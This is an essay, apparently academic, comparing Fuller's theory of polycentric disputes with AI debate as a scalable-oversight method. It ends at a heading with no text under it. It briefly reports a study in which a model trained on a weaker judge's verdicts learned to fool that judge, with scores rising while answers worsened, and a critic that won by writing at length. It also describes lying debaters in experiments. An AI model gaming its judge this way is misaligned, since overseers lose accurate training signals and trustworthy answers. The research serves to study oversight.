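# Polycentric disputes and the limits of adjudication as a model for AI debate

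## Courts and AI debate: the two procedures compared

A polycentric problem is one whose parts interact, so that settling one part changes the right answer to the others. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1978), in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, argued that courts cannot properly decide such problems, and lawyers have disagreed about his argument ever since. In AI debate, a much newer idea, two AI systems, the debaters, argue against each other before a less capable judge, who picks the winner. Developers can then use the verdicts to train AI systems on questions that people cannot check themselves. The procedure looks much like a trial, and some of its advocates hope to use it on questions of value and strategy, where one choice often depends on another. Fuller's objection to courts may therefore apply to AI debate too. How far it applies depends on what the two procedures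 have in common.

### Adjudication, contract and voting

Fuller thought that a definition of adjudication should start from the parties' presentation of evidence and argument, rather than from what judges do, which is probably where most people would start. A judge at a livestock fair has the title and a duty to be impartial, and a baseball umpire has the duty without the title, but neither has to hear evidence and argument before deciding, though the livestock judge may choose to let the owners make their case.

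He started instead from the people whom a decision affects, and asked how they take part in it. Adjudication, on this account, is a decision procedure in which those affected take part by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments to an impartial judge. The judge comes second. If people are to have a real chance to prove and argue, someone has to be there to hear them, and that person cannot already have taken a side. (The account is older than its publication date. Fuller circulated a first version of *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978) at Harvard Law School in 1957 and revised it in 1959 and 1961. The *Harvard Law Review* printed an edited text, based on the 1961 version, in December 1978.)

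Reasoned argument also needs a principle to appeal to. Fuller borrowed an example from the logician Gottlob Frege, who noticed that the verb "to accuse" presupposes an accuser, an accused, someone who hears the accusation, an act, and a principle that condemns the act. Without the principle, there is nothing to reason about. Similarly, a person who says "give me that" may be begging or threatening, but a person who claims a *right* to the thing accepts that others can test the claim against some standard.

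People also argue over contracts and in elections, but they have no assurance of a hearing. A buyer can reason with a seller, but the seller can walk away in mid-sentence. A good campaigner can sway far more votes than his own, but people don't condemn a voter who falls asleep during a candidate's broadcast as they would a judge who slept through the lawyers' arguments. The legal duty to bargain in good faith in labor relations is the one unusual exception. A party to a contract is instead assured the power to agree or refuse, and a citizen in an election is assured a vote.

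How people take part in a decision affects what they can demand of the result. A farmer with too many potatoes and hardly any onions does well to trade some potatoes for onions, but the same trade would be foolish for a neighbor with a storehouse of onions and a single bushel of potatoes. Each can say whether a trade is good for him, and there is no further question of whether it is correct on general grounds. Elections are similar. On the barest view of democracy, which Fuller called impoverished, the majority gets its way simply because it is the majority, and voters need not defend their preferences rationally.

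The parties to a court case can contribute only proofs and reasons, so their participation is a farce if the judge ignores these and decides by throwing dice. Adjudication therefore has what Fuller called a "burden of rationality" that the other two procedures do not. He considered this burden both the strength and the weakness of adjudication. It is a weakness when the parts of a problem interact so heavily that neither side can tell what its arguments should prove.

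### How AI debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses the problem of training AI systems when people cannot judge their answers. Developers train these systems partly on human judgments of their behavior, which can work even when the human could not do the task. Few people could control a robot well enough to make it do a backflip, but most can tell a good backflip from a bad one, and a learning algorithm can use that judgment as its signal. But a long proof or a detailed plan may contain a flaw too subtle for the person checking it to see.

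One remedy is to train an AI system to point out flaws. But its criticism may be wrong or too subtle to judge, so another system has to check that criticism, and so on. Debate ends this regress by having two systems answer each other until the remaining dispute is simple enough for a person to decide.

In AI debate, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They may give the same answer, though debate is most useful when their answers conflict. They then take turns making brief statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

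A learning algorithm then adjusts the debaters so that they are more likely to win. One AI system can play both sides, much as programs have learned Go by playing against themselves, which keeps the sides evenly matched. Since human judges are slow and expensive, a second model can learn to predict their verdicts and replace them most of the time.

The verdicts in AI debate serve as a training signal rather than settling anyone's dispute, as a court's would. They are meant to produce a system that gives answers it could defend, so after training it can state an answer without holding a debate. The method depends on the assumption that, in a debate, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues offered some theoretical support for this assumption, including a mathematical analogy in which a limited judge can settle questions far harder than any it could check alone. They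 also said that whether the assumption holds in a particular setting is a matter for experiment.

### Alaska or Bali

*AI Safety via Debate* (2018) explains the game with an example about choosing a holiday. Alice, the first debater, proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so if the debate stopped there, the judge would choose Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. That would rule out Bali, but Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater can think of nothing more that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, ends the example with the expedited passport, and Bali wins.

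By this point, the judge has heard only one branch of a huge tree of possible points and replies. Nobody has mentioned Bali's beaches, how warm Alaska gets in summer, or that Hawaii is both hot and inside the United States. Alice cannot switch to another branch. If she drops Alaska and proposes Hawaii, she loses, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska.

One branch of the argument is enough only if the debaters are good. If Alice could have won by complaining about the heat, she would have done so, so her choice of the passport argument is evidence that her other lines were no better. Irving and Askell sketched one of those other lines, which Alice also loses. She says that Bali is too hot, Bob replies that the judge prefers too hot to too cold, Alice says that Alaska is pleasant in summer, and Bob points out that it is January.

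So the judge can settle the question by finding out a single fact, whether the passport can arrive in time. It also matters that the passport office takes two weeks regardless of anything else the two sides are arguing about, such as whether the judge likes beaches.

The one experiment Irving and colleagues reported has much the same structure. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognize handwritten digits from a few pixels. Two debaters, who could see the whole image, argued for different digits, one true and one false, and took turns revealing three pixels each. The judge identified the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time.

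That second figure depends on a rule that the liar had to name one false digit at the start and stick to it. When the liar could keep its options open and win if the judge settled on any wrong digit, the honest debater's success rate fell to 74.4%. One purpose of written pleadings in court is similarly to stop a party from changing its story as the evidence comes in. The test was easy in other respects, since a debater could choose misleading pixels but could not forge them, and every image had a right answer.

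### What the two have in common

In both procedures, two opposing sides look for flaws in each other's case, which helps a judge who could not have found those flaws alone. The judge in an accident case did not see the accident and is rarely an engineer, and the judge of an AI debate may know much less than the debaters about everything in question. The judge's task is manageable because the two sides narrow the dispute as they argue. They set aside points that they agree on or that would not change the outcome, and the judge has to rule only on the rest.

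Irving and colleagues compared AI debate to legal argument, in which experts explain the details of a case to judges and juries who have no training in the field. They noted that a better understanding of when this reaches the truth would help in designing AI debates. Fuller's essay is a natural place to look for that understanding because it attributes adjudication's failures to the form of the procedure, not to lazy or biased judges. Unlike litigants, however, Alice and Bob may choose what to argue for, and the choice of holiday doesn't affect them because neither is going.

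Debate also depends on the judge, and evidence about judges was thin from the start. Irving and Askell suspected that debate would help judges above some threshold of ability reach better answers, but would amplify the biases of judges below it. They did not know which side of the threshold people fall on, and the threshold itself was only an intuition.

### Why the comparison matters now

Until recently, work on AI debate was mostly theory and small experiments with untrained debaters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems using only the verdicts of a weaker model. When the weaker model judged solutions unaided, the trained model learned to fool it, and its scores kept rising while its answers got worse. Adding an opponent that criticized each solution largely prevented this. Accuracy peaked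 at 74.7%, against 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. The gain at the peak is small, and the researchers put more weight on accuracy holding up afterward instead of declining. They also had to cap the critic's word count, because in early runs the judge mistook length for correctness and the critic won nearly every time by writing at length.

Mathematics was a convenient test, however, because the problems had known answers, which let the researchers measure how well the method worked. There is little need for a debate where such answers exist. Kenton and colleagues said that debate is most needed where there are no known answers, and their examples include open-ended research and "navigating subjective value judgments and tradeoffs." Irving and Askell had already noted that without an independent source of truth, there is no direct way to measure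 whether a debate reached the right result.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) considered the same kind of task in their theoretical paper *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. They observed that many tasks have "inherently subjective or fuzzy descriptions," so a human has to judge the results. They imagined an AI system that carries out a whole social science research project. Such a project involves many separate decisions, each with several defensible options, and even an expert would struggle to judge the finished product as a whole. The hope is that debaters can focus on one flaw after another until they reach something a person can assess.

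In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) consider tasks that have no clear criteria of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as steering a body of research and dividing resources among its directions. They treat debate as a candidate method for such tasks, but doubt that it can yet handle evidence whose errors are linked. If ten papers each suggest that an AI system is safe but all rest on the same mistaken assumption, they are much weaker evidence than ten independent findings. The paper's point is about how pieces of evidence depend on each other, whereas Fuller's was about how parts of a decision do, but in both cases a judge who takes the items one at a time can go wrong.

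Irving and colleagues raised a similar doubt in the original proposal, noting that a debate follows one line of argument while many judgments have to combine several. One debater can sum up all the considerations and let the other attack any part of the summary. This works perfectly when the considerations simply add up, but Irving and colleagues were not sure it gives the right result in general.

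In the holiday example, suppose that a family has to choose a place, a month and a budget. The best month depends on the place, the affordable places depend on the month, and the grandparents will come only for some combinations. The passport problem can still rule out Bali. But Alice and Bob can't debate "should we go in July?" on its own, because the answer depends on the other choices, which in turn depend on the month. If courts fail on problems whose parts interact in this way, does AI debate fail on them too, and for the same reasons?

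## Fuller's argument that some problems cannot be adjudicated

In *Collective Bargaining and the Arbitrator* (1962), Fuller argued that adjudication, like any procedure for making decisions, suits some questions and not others. He compared it to voting, which can choose a president or approve a bond issue, but which nobody would use to decide where to send troops during an attack. To find the limits of adjudication, he asked whether the affected parties could still participate meaningfully, through proofs and arguments, if a court took on a given task.

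Fuller did not number the steps of his argument, but it runs roughly like this:

1. In adjudication, by definition, those affected take part by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments.
2. Taking part in this way means something only if there is an issue for the parties to argue about and the decision answers to reasons.
3. In a polycentric problem no such issue stays fixed, because what a party should try to prove about one part depends on how the other parts come out.
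4. So the parties to a polycentric problem cannot take part meaningfully through proofs and arguments.

Conclusion: a problem that is polycentric enough lies beyond the proper limits of adjudication.

Fuller's conclusion is limited to adjudication as a procedure. He accepted that a court may have to do the best it can with a polycentric problem in an emergency or under a clear constitutional command. He argued only that it could not do so while keeping to the restraints that normally bind a judge.

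### The Timken paintings

Some disputes suit a hearing well. An employee claims a week's vacation, and the company replies that the contract gives him none. The arbitrator has to answer yes or no. In another case, a plaintiff asks for $10,000 in damages and the defendant offers nothing. The right figure may be anywhere in between, but the possible answers lie along a straight line, as Fuller put it, and each side knows whether to argue for a higher or lower amount. Many cases combine the two types of question (whether the defendant owes anything and, if so, how much) without special difficulty.

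Fuller took his main example of a problem unsuited to adjudication from the newspapers. In 1959 a wealthy woman named Timken died in New York and left a collection of paintings, worth millions of dollars, to the Metropolitan Museum and the National Gallery of Art "in equal shares." Her will did not specify which museum should get which painting. The paintings came from different periods, countries and schools, and each museum wanted those that would best complement what it already owned. Fuller observed that if the Gallery got the Renoir, it might be less eager for the Cézanne and more eager for the Bellows.

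If a judge had heard argument on the division, it is hard to say what the Gallery's lawyer should have tried to prove, because whether the Gallery should have the Cézanne depends on how the other paintings are divided. Fuller pictured the possible divisions as scattered over "a checkerboard of possibilities" rather than along a line, so the best division might be only a few moves away from the worst. To find the best one by argument, the court would have to set out an almost endless series of complete divisions of the collection and direct the museums to address each in turn.

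Fuller suspected that a judge in this position would start to mediate, or would fall back on the old rule for dividing an inheritance, in which the elder brother makes two piles and the younger chooses one. A lawyer for one of the museums told the court that they were good friends and would work it out somehow, and they reached an agreement without the judge having to do either.

Polycentricity is distinct from two other reasons a case can be hard. The first is that there may be no standard by which to decide it. Fuller agreed that argument is pointless then, but he treated this as a separate problem because polycentric problems often have good standards. Building a bridge is a rational process throughout, for example, but nobody could show that one girder should meet another at an angle of eighteen degrees without considering the rest of the bridge. The second is that the facts may be difficult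 to establish. Theil (2015) points out in *Polycentricity*, in a discussion of environmental cases, that this is not what Fuller meant. The two museums could agree on every fact about every painting and still have no fixed question to argue about.

### Why litigants need a sequence of issues

*A Process Perspective on Judicial Review* (Henderson, 2014), a law review article that builds on Fuller's work, contains an engineering example that clarifies the third premise. The right size for a car's gas tank depends on the car's mileage, its weight, the space available and the risk of fire in a crash. A designer might enlarge the tank to make up for poor mileage, but the larger tank makes the car heavier, which lowers the mileage again and changes the handling. By contrast, when an engineer can work out how much weight a structure can bear by measuring each component separately, one after another,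 Henderson calls the problem "unicentric" rather than polycentric, though the work may take a long time.

Litigants need unicentric problems, in which they can lead the judge through one issue after another to a verdict. Much of the law exists to set out that sequence of issues in advance. For example, whether a homeowner acted "reasonably" against an intruder is an open-ended question. Henderson imagines courts gradually replacing it with narrower ones, such as whether the intruder seemed to threaten deadly force, whether the homeowner believed it, and whether the force used was more than seemed necessary. Each side then knows what it has to prove. Without such questions, the parties can only present their facts and hope that the judge sympathizes. Henderson compares them to an employee in one of Fuller's examples who has no right to a raise and can only plead the needs of his family.

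A court might try to avoid the difficulty by asking a yes-or-no question about a finished design, such as whether a car is reasonably safe. Henderson thinks this helps somewhat, especially when the plaintiff has to propose a specific alternative. But to judge whether the whole design is reasonable, the court still has to weigh its parts against each other, much as the designer did.

### Why the number of parties is not the main difficulty

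Fuller next imagined a socialist country in which courts set all wages and prices. He thought the fundamental problem would be that a court could not list the affected parties before the hearing, because who they are depends on what it decides. If the price of aluminum rises, the demand for thirty kinds of steel and twenty kinds of plastic may change, along with their proper prices, and each of those changes has effects of its own. A rise of three cents a pound would have different effects from a rise of four or five cents, and might affect different people. Courts would also be too slow, and too many people would have a stake in each decision, but Fuller considered these problems less fundamental.

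The price example also complicates the contrast between a straight line and a checkerboard. Possible prices of three, four or five cents lie along a line, just as possible damages do. A price is harder to argue about because changing it also changes the right answers to other questions.

Fuller compared polycentric problems to a spider web. A pull on one strand spreads tension through the whole web in a complicated pattern. Pulling twice as hard produces a different pattern rather than simply doubling the old one, particularly if a weak strand snaps. So a court that learned the effect of a small change would still not know the effect of a large one.

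His simplest example is a football team. Suppose a court had to assign eleven players to their positions. All eleven could fit in the courtroom and have their say. But putting Jones at quarterback affects the other ten differently from putting him at left end, so none of them can argue for his own position without assuming something about everyone else's. Hearing everyone would not have been the difficulty in the Timken case either, since it had only two parties and both could have appeared in court.

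Summaries of Fuller often miss this point. Theil names the vast number of affected people as one of the two defining features of a polycentric problem. In *Polycentricity*, a history of the concept, Aligica and Tarko (2012) attribute the risk of judicial error to the number of parties an issue affects. Polycentric decisions often affect many people who have no voice in court, which is a serious objection to letting courts make them. But a court could reduce that difficulty by hearing more people. In the Timken case, a court could have heard everyone concerned and still had no fixed issue to put to them.

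### The railway underpass and the role of precedent

Fuller thought that almost every case has some polycentric elements, often hidden, so problems do not divide neatly into those that courts can handle and those they cannot. Suppose that someone injured at a railway crossing sues the railway, and the court holds that the railway was negligent not to build an underpass there. Nothing distinguishes this crossing from the others on the line, so the ruling in effect requires underpasses everywhere. But building them all might kill more people, through blasting accidents for example, than would die if the railway put up warning signs instead. The court would then have set a bad safety policy for the entire railway while believing it was settling a dispute between two parties.

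This example fits the definition less well than the others. If the crossings are alike, and building an underpass kills more people than it saves, then building one is a mistake at every crossing. The right answers do not depend on each other in the way that the museums' claims to the Renoir and the Cézanne do. Precedent connects the crossings by leading later courts to repeat one court's mistake, and the people who might die in the blasting are not represented in the case. Fuller seems to have used "polycentric" more loosely here, for any decision whose effects reach beyond what the parties can bring before the court.

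The looser sense helps explain why Fuller cared about how courts treat precedent. He argued that if later judges can reinterpret an earlier ruling when unforeseen problems arise, the courts as a whole can absorb much hidden polycentricity. For example, when a second injured person sues, the railway can bring evidence about the blasting, and the court can narrow its rule. Fuller described this as a collaboration among judges "projected through time." If judges apply precedents strictly and literally, they can't make these adjustments, and adjudication is suited to fewer problems.

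In discussing precedent, Fuller did not address the fact that correcting mistakes through precedent requires a series of similar cases, and mistakes that people can live with until the next case. Such correction would have done little for the Timken paintings, which had to be divided only once.

Polycentricity is a matter of degree, so a judge needs to know how much of it makes a dispute unsuitable for adjudication. Fuller set the limit at the point where the polycentric elements have become "so significant and predominant" that the parties can no longer take part meaningfully. He gave no way to measure this, so two lawyers who accepted everything he wrote could still disagree about almost any case.

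### What happens when a judge tries anyway

Fuller expected several kinds of trouble when judges take on polycentric problems. The simplest is that the decision does not work and has effects that nobody foresaw. In *Confronting the problem of polycentricity in enforcing the socio-economic rights* (2008), Mbazira reports from Fuller's essay that people then ignore the decision, or the court withdraws or modifies it, sometimes repeatedly.

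A judge who anticipates this may look for the missing information outside the hearing. Theil's list of the consequences that Fuller feared includes judges bringing in selected people from outside the case and making assumptions about the facts. Looking outside the hearing may well improve the decision, but if a judge confers privately with one side, the other no longer knows what it has to answer. Fuller argued that meeting both sides separately does not solve this problem, because each must then rely on the judge's honesty and intelligence to learn what the other has been saying.

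Judges may also recast the problem to look like one that courts usually decide. This can be hard to notice because the hearing then goes smoothly. A judge in the Timken case, for instance, might have ruled that "equal shares" meant equal market value. Appraisers would have testified, lawyers would have cross-examined them, and the judge could have written a careful opinion. But nobody would have asked which paintings each museum needed, which was the museums' main concern when they divided the paintings themselves.

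### How an arbitrator might set a wage scale

Fuller published parts of his argument in the early 1960s but never the whole essay, apparently because he planned to expand it into a book. The 1962 paper, the more practical treatment, is about labor arbitrators, whom unions and companies choose to settle disputes under their contracts. Arbitrators can change their procedures more easily than courts can, so Fuller could ask which changes would help with a polycentric problem and what drawbacks each would have.

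His test case is a factory where union and management agree that some jobs pay too little compared with others. They set up a fund, equal to perhaps five cents an hour for everyone, to raise pay for different jobs by different amounts. If they cannot agree on the amounts, an arbitrator will decide. Because every job competes with every other for the same money, they cannot easily settle most of the jobs and leave only a few for the arbitrator. If the overall agreement fails, the tentative agreements on particular jobs lapse, and the arbitrator usually has to start from scratch.

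Fuller thought the arbitrator was in a worse position than a judge dividing the Timken paintings. The museums could have corrected a judge's worst mistakes by trading afterward. But unions and companies seldom renegotiate an arbitrator's award. Fuller believed this was partly because people want to think of the award as right in itself and not as a mere compromise. Reopening a wage scale would also stir up rivalries within the union.

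The obvious remedy is for the arbitrator to mediate, taking a draft to each side in turn and revising it until both can accept it. This may produce a reasonable wage scale, but the representatives will in effect have made a deal, including a compromise between different groups of union members, and presented it to those members as an impartial ruling. If mediation fails, the arbitrator has to go back to being a judge after hearing things in private that should not influence a judgment.

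Alternatively, the arbitrator can issue a complete but tentative award and ask both sides to show why it should not become final. Fuller thought this kept the arbitrator within the strictest limits of a judge's role, but he saw that a complicated case might need a series of tentative awards. People who have seen a raise in a draft will also resist losing it, even if the rest of the wage scale requires its removal.

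Fuller was more critical of the three-person board, in which a neutral chair sits between an arbitrator chosen by the company and one chosen by the union. If decisions need a majority, the chair has to win over one of the other two, and the hearing continues the bargaining that had already failed. Mbazira reads Fuller's longer essay as proposing such boards for polycentric disputes, but in the 1962 paper Fuller urged arbitrators to give them up almost entirely. He preferred a single arbitrator who would have to discuss an award with two advisers before making it final, but could reject their advice. The advisers would be named in advance, one for each side.

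The tentative award and the named advisers both put a complete package in front of people who know where it will cause trouble. A worker's representative who could not say in the abstract what a welder should earn can still say what is wrong with a scale that pays welders less than painters, and to that extent the parties again have an issue to argue about.

Fuller wanted these devices only for the small share of arbitrations that plainly needed them. He admitted that relations within a factory are all connected, and that an arbitrator who relies only on what the parties present in open hearings will certainly make some mistakes that informal conversations would have prevented. He was willing to accept a certain number of these mistakes to protect the parties' right to a real hearing.

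### Managers and bargains

Fuller saw managerial direction and contract as the only suitable methods for problems too polycentric for a court. Most football teams use managerial direction to assign positions. A coach can consider all eleven players at once, try one player at quarterback, and move four others the next day if it goes badly. He may listen to the players, but he does not owe them a hearing or a reasoned judgment. Henderson adds that highly polycentric problems call for a leap of judgment that takes in all the parts together, as when an architect designs a complex building. He argues that an individual or a very small group can make this leap, but a large group usually cannot.

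The museums used the second method. Bargaining lets two parties trade one painting against another and settle nothing until both accept the whole package. It also frees them from the burden of rationality, since neither museum has to prove that it should get the Renoir.

Fuller did not include voting among the methods suited to polycentric problems. He thought majorities are poor at rearranging relations within their own group, because 51 percent who slightly prefer one arrangement can outvote 49 percent who strongly prefer another, even when a deal would leave everyone better off. He did think legislatures can handle polycentric problems, as Theil notes with some surprise, but only because legislators bargain with each other.

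Both alternatives have flaws. A manager may know or care too little about the people concerned, and a bargain favors whoever can more easily walk away. When Fuller assigned a problem to managers or bargainers, he claimed that their procedures, unlike a court's, do not depend on a fixed issue to argue about. He did not promise that they would solve the problem well.

### Polanyi's use of the word

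Fuller took the word "polycentric" from *The Logic of Liberty* (1951) by Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher. Polanyi was interested in order that nobody designs. *Michael Polanyi and Spontaneous Order, 1941-1951* (Jacobs, 1997) quotes his view that there are tasks "which if manageable can only be performed by spontaneous mutual adjustments." In a market, for example, each producer responds to what other producers and customers have done. Scientists likewise choose their problems in light of each other's results.

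Polanyi used this idea to argue against central planning. As Aligica and Tarko explain, a single authority that took over such a task would lose all the separate initiatives on which the task depends. Polanyi estimated that putting 100,000 businesses under central control would cut their rate of production to one hundred-thousandth of what it had been.

One of Polanyi's main examples of successful mutual adjustment was the common law. Each judge takes earlier decisions into account and makes a new one that later judges must consider in turn. Polanyi therefore treats the courts as a successful polycentric system, while Fuller argues that they are unsuited to polycentric problems. Swaminathan, in *What the Centipede Knows*, concludes that Fuller's use of the word is "borrowed, but unrelated."

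He is right that the meanings differ. Polanyi used the word for an arrangement in which many people make decisions, while Fuller used it for the structure of a problem, which may face only one person. The two are easily confused. Aligica and Tarko describe Fuller's polycentric disputes as having many "decision centers," but in the Timken case the many centers were the paintings, and the people involved were two museums and one judge.

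"Unrelated" still seems too strong. Fuller's court that sets every wage and price is in effect Polanyi's central planner, and it fails for much the same reason. Fuller's hope that successive judges will correct each other's precedents is also close to Polanyi's account of the common law. They differed more over managers. Jacobs notes that Polanyi accepted planning as often the more efficient way to organize a small group, but he thought large groups could only organize themselves. Fuller's general recommendation of managerial direction works well for a football team but is much less convincing for setting the price of aluminum.

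### The premise that carries the most weight

Fuller's first premise is a definition, and others could choose a different one. Someone who defined adjudication as the work of a judge could say that a judge who consults people privately is still adjudicating, though in an unusual way. The second premise is hard to deny.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise, that in a polycentric problem no issue stays fixed. This premise is about problems rather than courts, so it would matter even in a hearing where nobody had a personal stake. Fuller supported it with examples but did not try to prove it. The examples are persuasive as long as the parties argue about one painting, one player or one price at a time. But a complete division of the paintings is a fixed issue. The Metropolitan could show that one division is worse for both museums than another, and a judge could understand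 the proof.

Fuller knew this, since his own advice to arbitrators depends on it. He answered that there are too many packages to go through, and that correcting one part of a package upsets the others. That answer depends on three quantities he did not measure: how many packages there are, how strongly their parts interact, and how quickly argument can get from a bad package to a good one.

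## How interaction defeats decisions made one issue at a time

Interaction is how much the value of one choice depends on another. It can make a series of separate decisions lead to a bad overall result, even when there are very few possible combinations of choices. An invented example with four paintings, loosely based on the Timken case, shows this.

### Four paintings and two museums

Museums M and G have to share paintings R, C, B and H, and each must take two. Each museum scores the paintings by how much they would add to its collection:

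| | R | C | B | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museum M | 10 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Museum G | 9 | 9 | 5 | 7 |

R and C hang well together, and so do B and H. Either museum gains 8 more points if it gets both R and C, or both B and H.

A judge who takes one painting at a time gives each to the museum that values it more. M gets R (10 points against 9) and B (6 against 5), while G gets C (9 against 8) and H (7 against 5). Each ruling is right on its own terms, and the losing lawyer could not honestly have disputed it. But the four rulings together break up both pairs, and each museum ends up with 16 points. There are only six ways to divide the paintings, and two of the others are better for both museums:

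| M takes | G takes | M's score | G's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, B | C, H | 16 | 16 |
| R, C | B, H | 26 | 20 |
| B, H | R, C | 19 | 26 |
| R, H | C, B | 15 | 14 |
| C, B | R, H | 14 | 16 |
| C, H | R, B | 13 | 14 |

An appeal court that reviewed each ruling separately would find no errors. It also could not improve the result by moving one painting, because the museum that gave it up would drop from 16 points to 10 or fewer, and the other would have three paintings, which the rules forbid. But if M traded B for G's C, M would rise to 26 points and G to 20. If the museums were bargaining, they would probably find this trade quickly, but it changes two rulings at once. An AI debate confined to painting R would go wrong in the same way as the hearing, because it is true that M values R more.

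That leaves the choice between the two good packages. Both museums would rather have R and C than B and H. The scores add up to 46 if M gets R and C, and to 45 if G does, but this difference matters only if a point means the same to both museums and the goal is the highest total. G has no obvious reason to accept either assumption. Which museum should get the better pair is a question of fairness that can't be decided from the scores. The old rule that one side divides and the other chooses doesn't resolve it either. The museum that divided would do best to put R with C and B with H, and the other would then take R and C. The rule therefore produces a good package whichever museum divides, but the museums would have to agree on who does.

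A judge could reasonably hear argument on the fairness question, since the issue is fixed by then, but reaching a fixed issue was the hard part for a court.

### How the order of the rulings changes the result

The judge might do better by taking earlier awards into account. Suppose the judge decides R first and awards it to M. Painting C is then worth 16 points to M (8 on its own plus 8 for completing the pair) and 9 to G. The judge therefore gives C to M, which results in a good package.

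But if B comes up straight after R, M wins B too, by 6 points to 5. M then has its two paintings, and G gets C and H. The four paintings could come up in 24 orders. Eight give R and C to M, eight give them to G, and eight lead to the poor division in which each museum has 16 points. The order in which the court takes up the paintings therefore determines which museum gets the better pair, if either does.

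Polanyi was more hopeful about working on one part at a time. In a passage of *The Logic of Liberty* quoted in Club Troppo's *Markets as 'causal spread'* (2020), he wrote that a wide range of polycentric problems can be handled by a method of approximation, dealing with each center in turn while supposing the others fixed. The method can work on the paintings. Under the poor division, C is worth 16 points to M and 9 to G, so it moves to M. After that move, B is worth 6 to M and 13 to G, so it moves to G, and the result is a good package.

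Halfway through, however, M has three paintings and 32 points, and G has one painting and 7 points. An engineer can work through such a stage on paper because nobody has to live with it. But if each court ruling takes effect, G would be right to object.

### When interaction changes the answer

There is a simple formula for the interaction between two choices. Pahujani and Krug (2025), in *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes*, use it for genes, but it works for paintings as well:

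interaction = value of both + value of neither − value of the first alone − value of the second alone

For museum M and paintings R and C, this is 26 + 0 − 10 − 8 = 8. A result of zero would mean that each painting was worth the same to M with or without the other.

Interaction does not always change which answer is better. A good lock is worth more on a strong door than on a flimsy one, but it may be worth having on either. In that case, a buyer can decide whether to fit the lock without considering the door, but has to consider the door when deciding how much to pay.

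In other cases, the better answer on one issue depends on how another is decided, but the second doesn't depend on the first. Whether a defendant should pay damages depends on whether he broke the contract, but not vice versa, so a court can decide the breach first. Much of the legal sequencing that Henderson describes works because of this one-way dependence.

Who should get C depends on who has R. If M has R, C should go to M, but if G has R, C is worth 17 points to G and only 8 to M. Who should get R likewise depends on who has C. Neither question naturally comes first, and a wrong answer to one makes the wrong answer to the other look right.

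*Relation Between the Number of Peaks and the Number of Reciprocal Sign Epistatic Interactions* (Saona, Kondrashov and Khudiakova, 2022) proves a theorem from biology about this kind of mutual dependence, in which each of two changes can turn from helpful to harmful depending on the other. The theorem applies to sets of yes-or-no choices in which every single change makes the result either better or worse. If such a problem has n "peaks", meaning combinations that no single change can improve, it must have at least n − 1 cases of mutual dependence. A problem with no mutual dependence therefore has only one peak, and anyone who keeps making single improvements will eventually reach the best answer. However, a problem with mutual dependence can also have only one peak.

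### The NK model

Ten yes-or-no choices have 1,024 possible combinations, and twenty have more than a million, so a table of every combination soon becomes impractical. The NK model shows what happens when larger problems are decided one issue at a time. Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues proposed it in the late 1980s to study how genes work together, according to *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model* (2025).

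The model has *N* yes-or-no choices. Each choice contributes a randomly drawn value that depends on its own setting and on the settings of *K* other choices. A searcher starts from some combination and changes one choice at a time, keeping a change only if the total improves. The search stops at a peak, where no single change improves the total, but this peak may be far from the best answer. A court or committee that changes one decision at a time can get stuck in the same way.

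When *K* is 0, the choices do not interact, so the searcher can find the better setting of each one separately. The only peak is the best combination.

At the other extreme, *K* is *N* − 1 and every choice affects the value of every other. Changing one choice then redraws all the contributions, so each combination has in effect its own random total. Pahujani and Krug give a short argument for the number of peaks in this case. Each combination has *N* neighbors, one for each choice that the searcher could change. It is a peak if it has the highest total in this group of *N* + 1, and since all the totals are random, the chance of that is 1/(*N* + 1). There are 2^*N* combinations, so the expected number of peaks is

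2^*N* / (*N* + 1).

For ten choices, the expected number of peaks is 1,024/11, or about 93, and all but one are dead ends. Their formula for the variance gives a standard deviation of about six, so the number varies little from one random case to another. For twenty choices, the expected number is about 50,000. Any given combination is less likely to be a peak with twenty choices than with ten, but there are so many more combinations that the searcher has far more places to get stuck.

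The management scholar Daniel Levinthal applied the model to organizations in *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes* (1997). When there are several peaks, an organization's founding form has a lasting effect, because gradual improvement takes the organization to a peak near where it began. That peak may be very far from the best one (Marengo, Settepanella and Valente, 2023). Researchers still use the model to study firms. In *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow* (2026), 100 simulated firms face the same problem from different starting points, and a larger *K* makes their local improvements harder to combine.

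Fuller relied on the gradual correction of precedents, which is also a search by small changes. Gradual correction could undo the underpass rule, but if several legal rules depend on each other, every small correction may make things worse even though a thorough reform would improve them.

The figure of 93 is an extreme case, however. Pahujani and Krug call it "bizarre" to suppose that a single mutation gives an organism an entirely new, random fitness, and exchanging one painting does not make the rest of a museum's collection unrecognizable. Counting peaks also says little about how easily a searcher can reach a good one. In one study that they discuss, of nine positions in a gene of the bacterium *E. coli*, there were many peaks but also plenty of routes on which every step was an improvement. Another study looked at 15 mutations that separate the original Covid virus from an Omicron variant.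 These mutations could have occurred in about 1.3 trillion different orders, and in none of them did every step improve the virus's grip on human cells. (The researchers concluded that Omicron had spread by evading immunity instead.)

The kind of interaction also matters. Sometimes each addition is worth less the more one already has, as when the Gallery became less eager for the Cézanne after getting the Renoir. Pahujani and Krug show that if this holds throughout a problem, one can start with nothing and reach any peak by adding its parts in any order. Every step is an improvement, so nobody has to accept a loss on the way, as G had to when C moved to M. There may still be several peaks, and the early choices may determine which one the searcher reaches.

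### When separate decisions are safe

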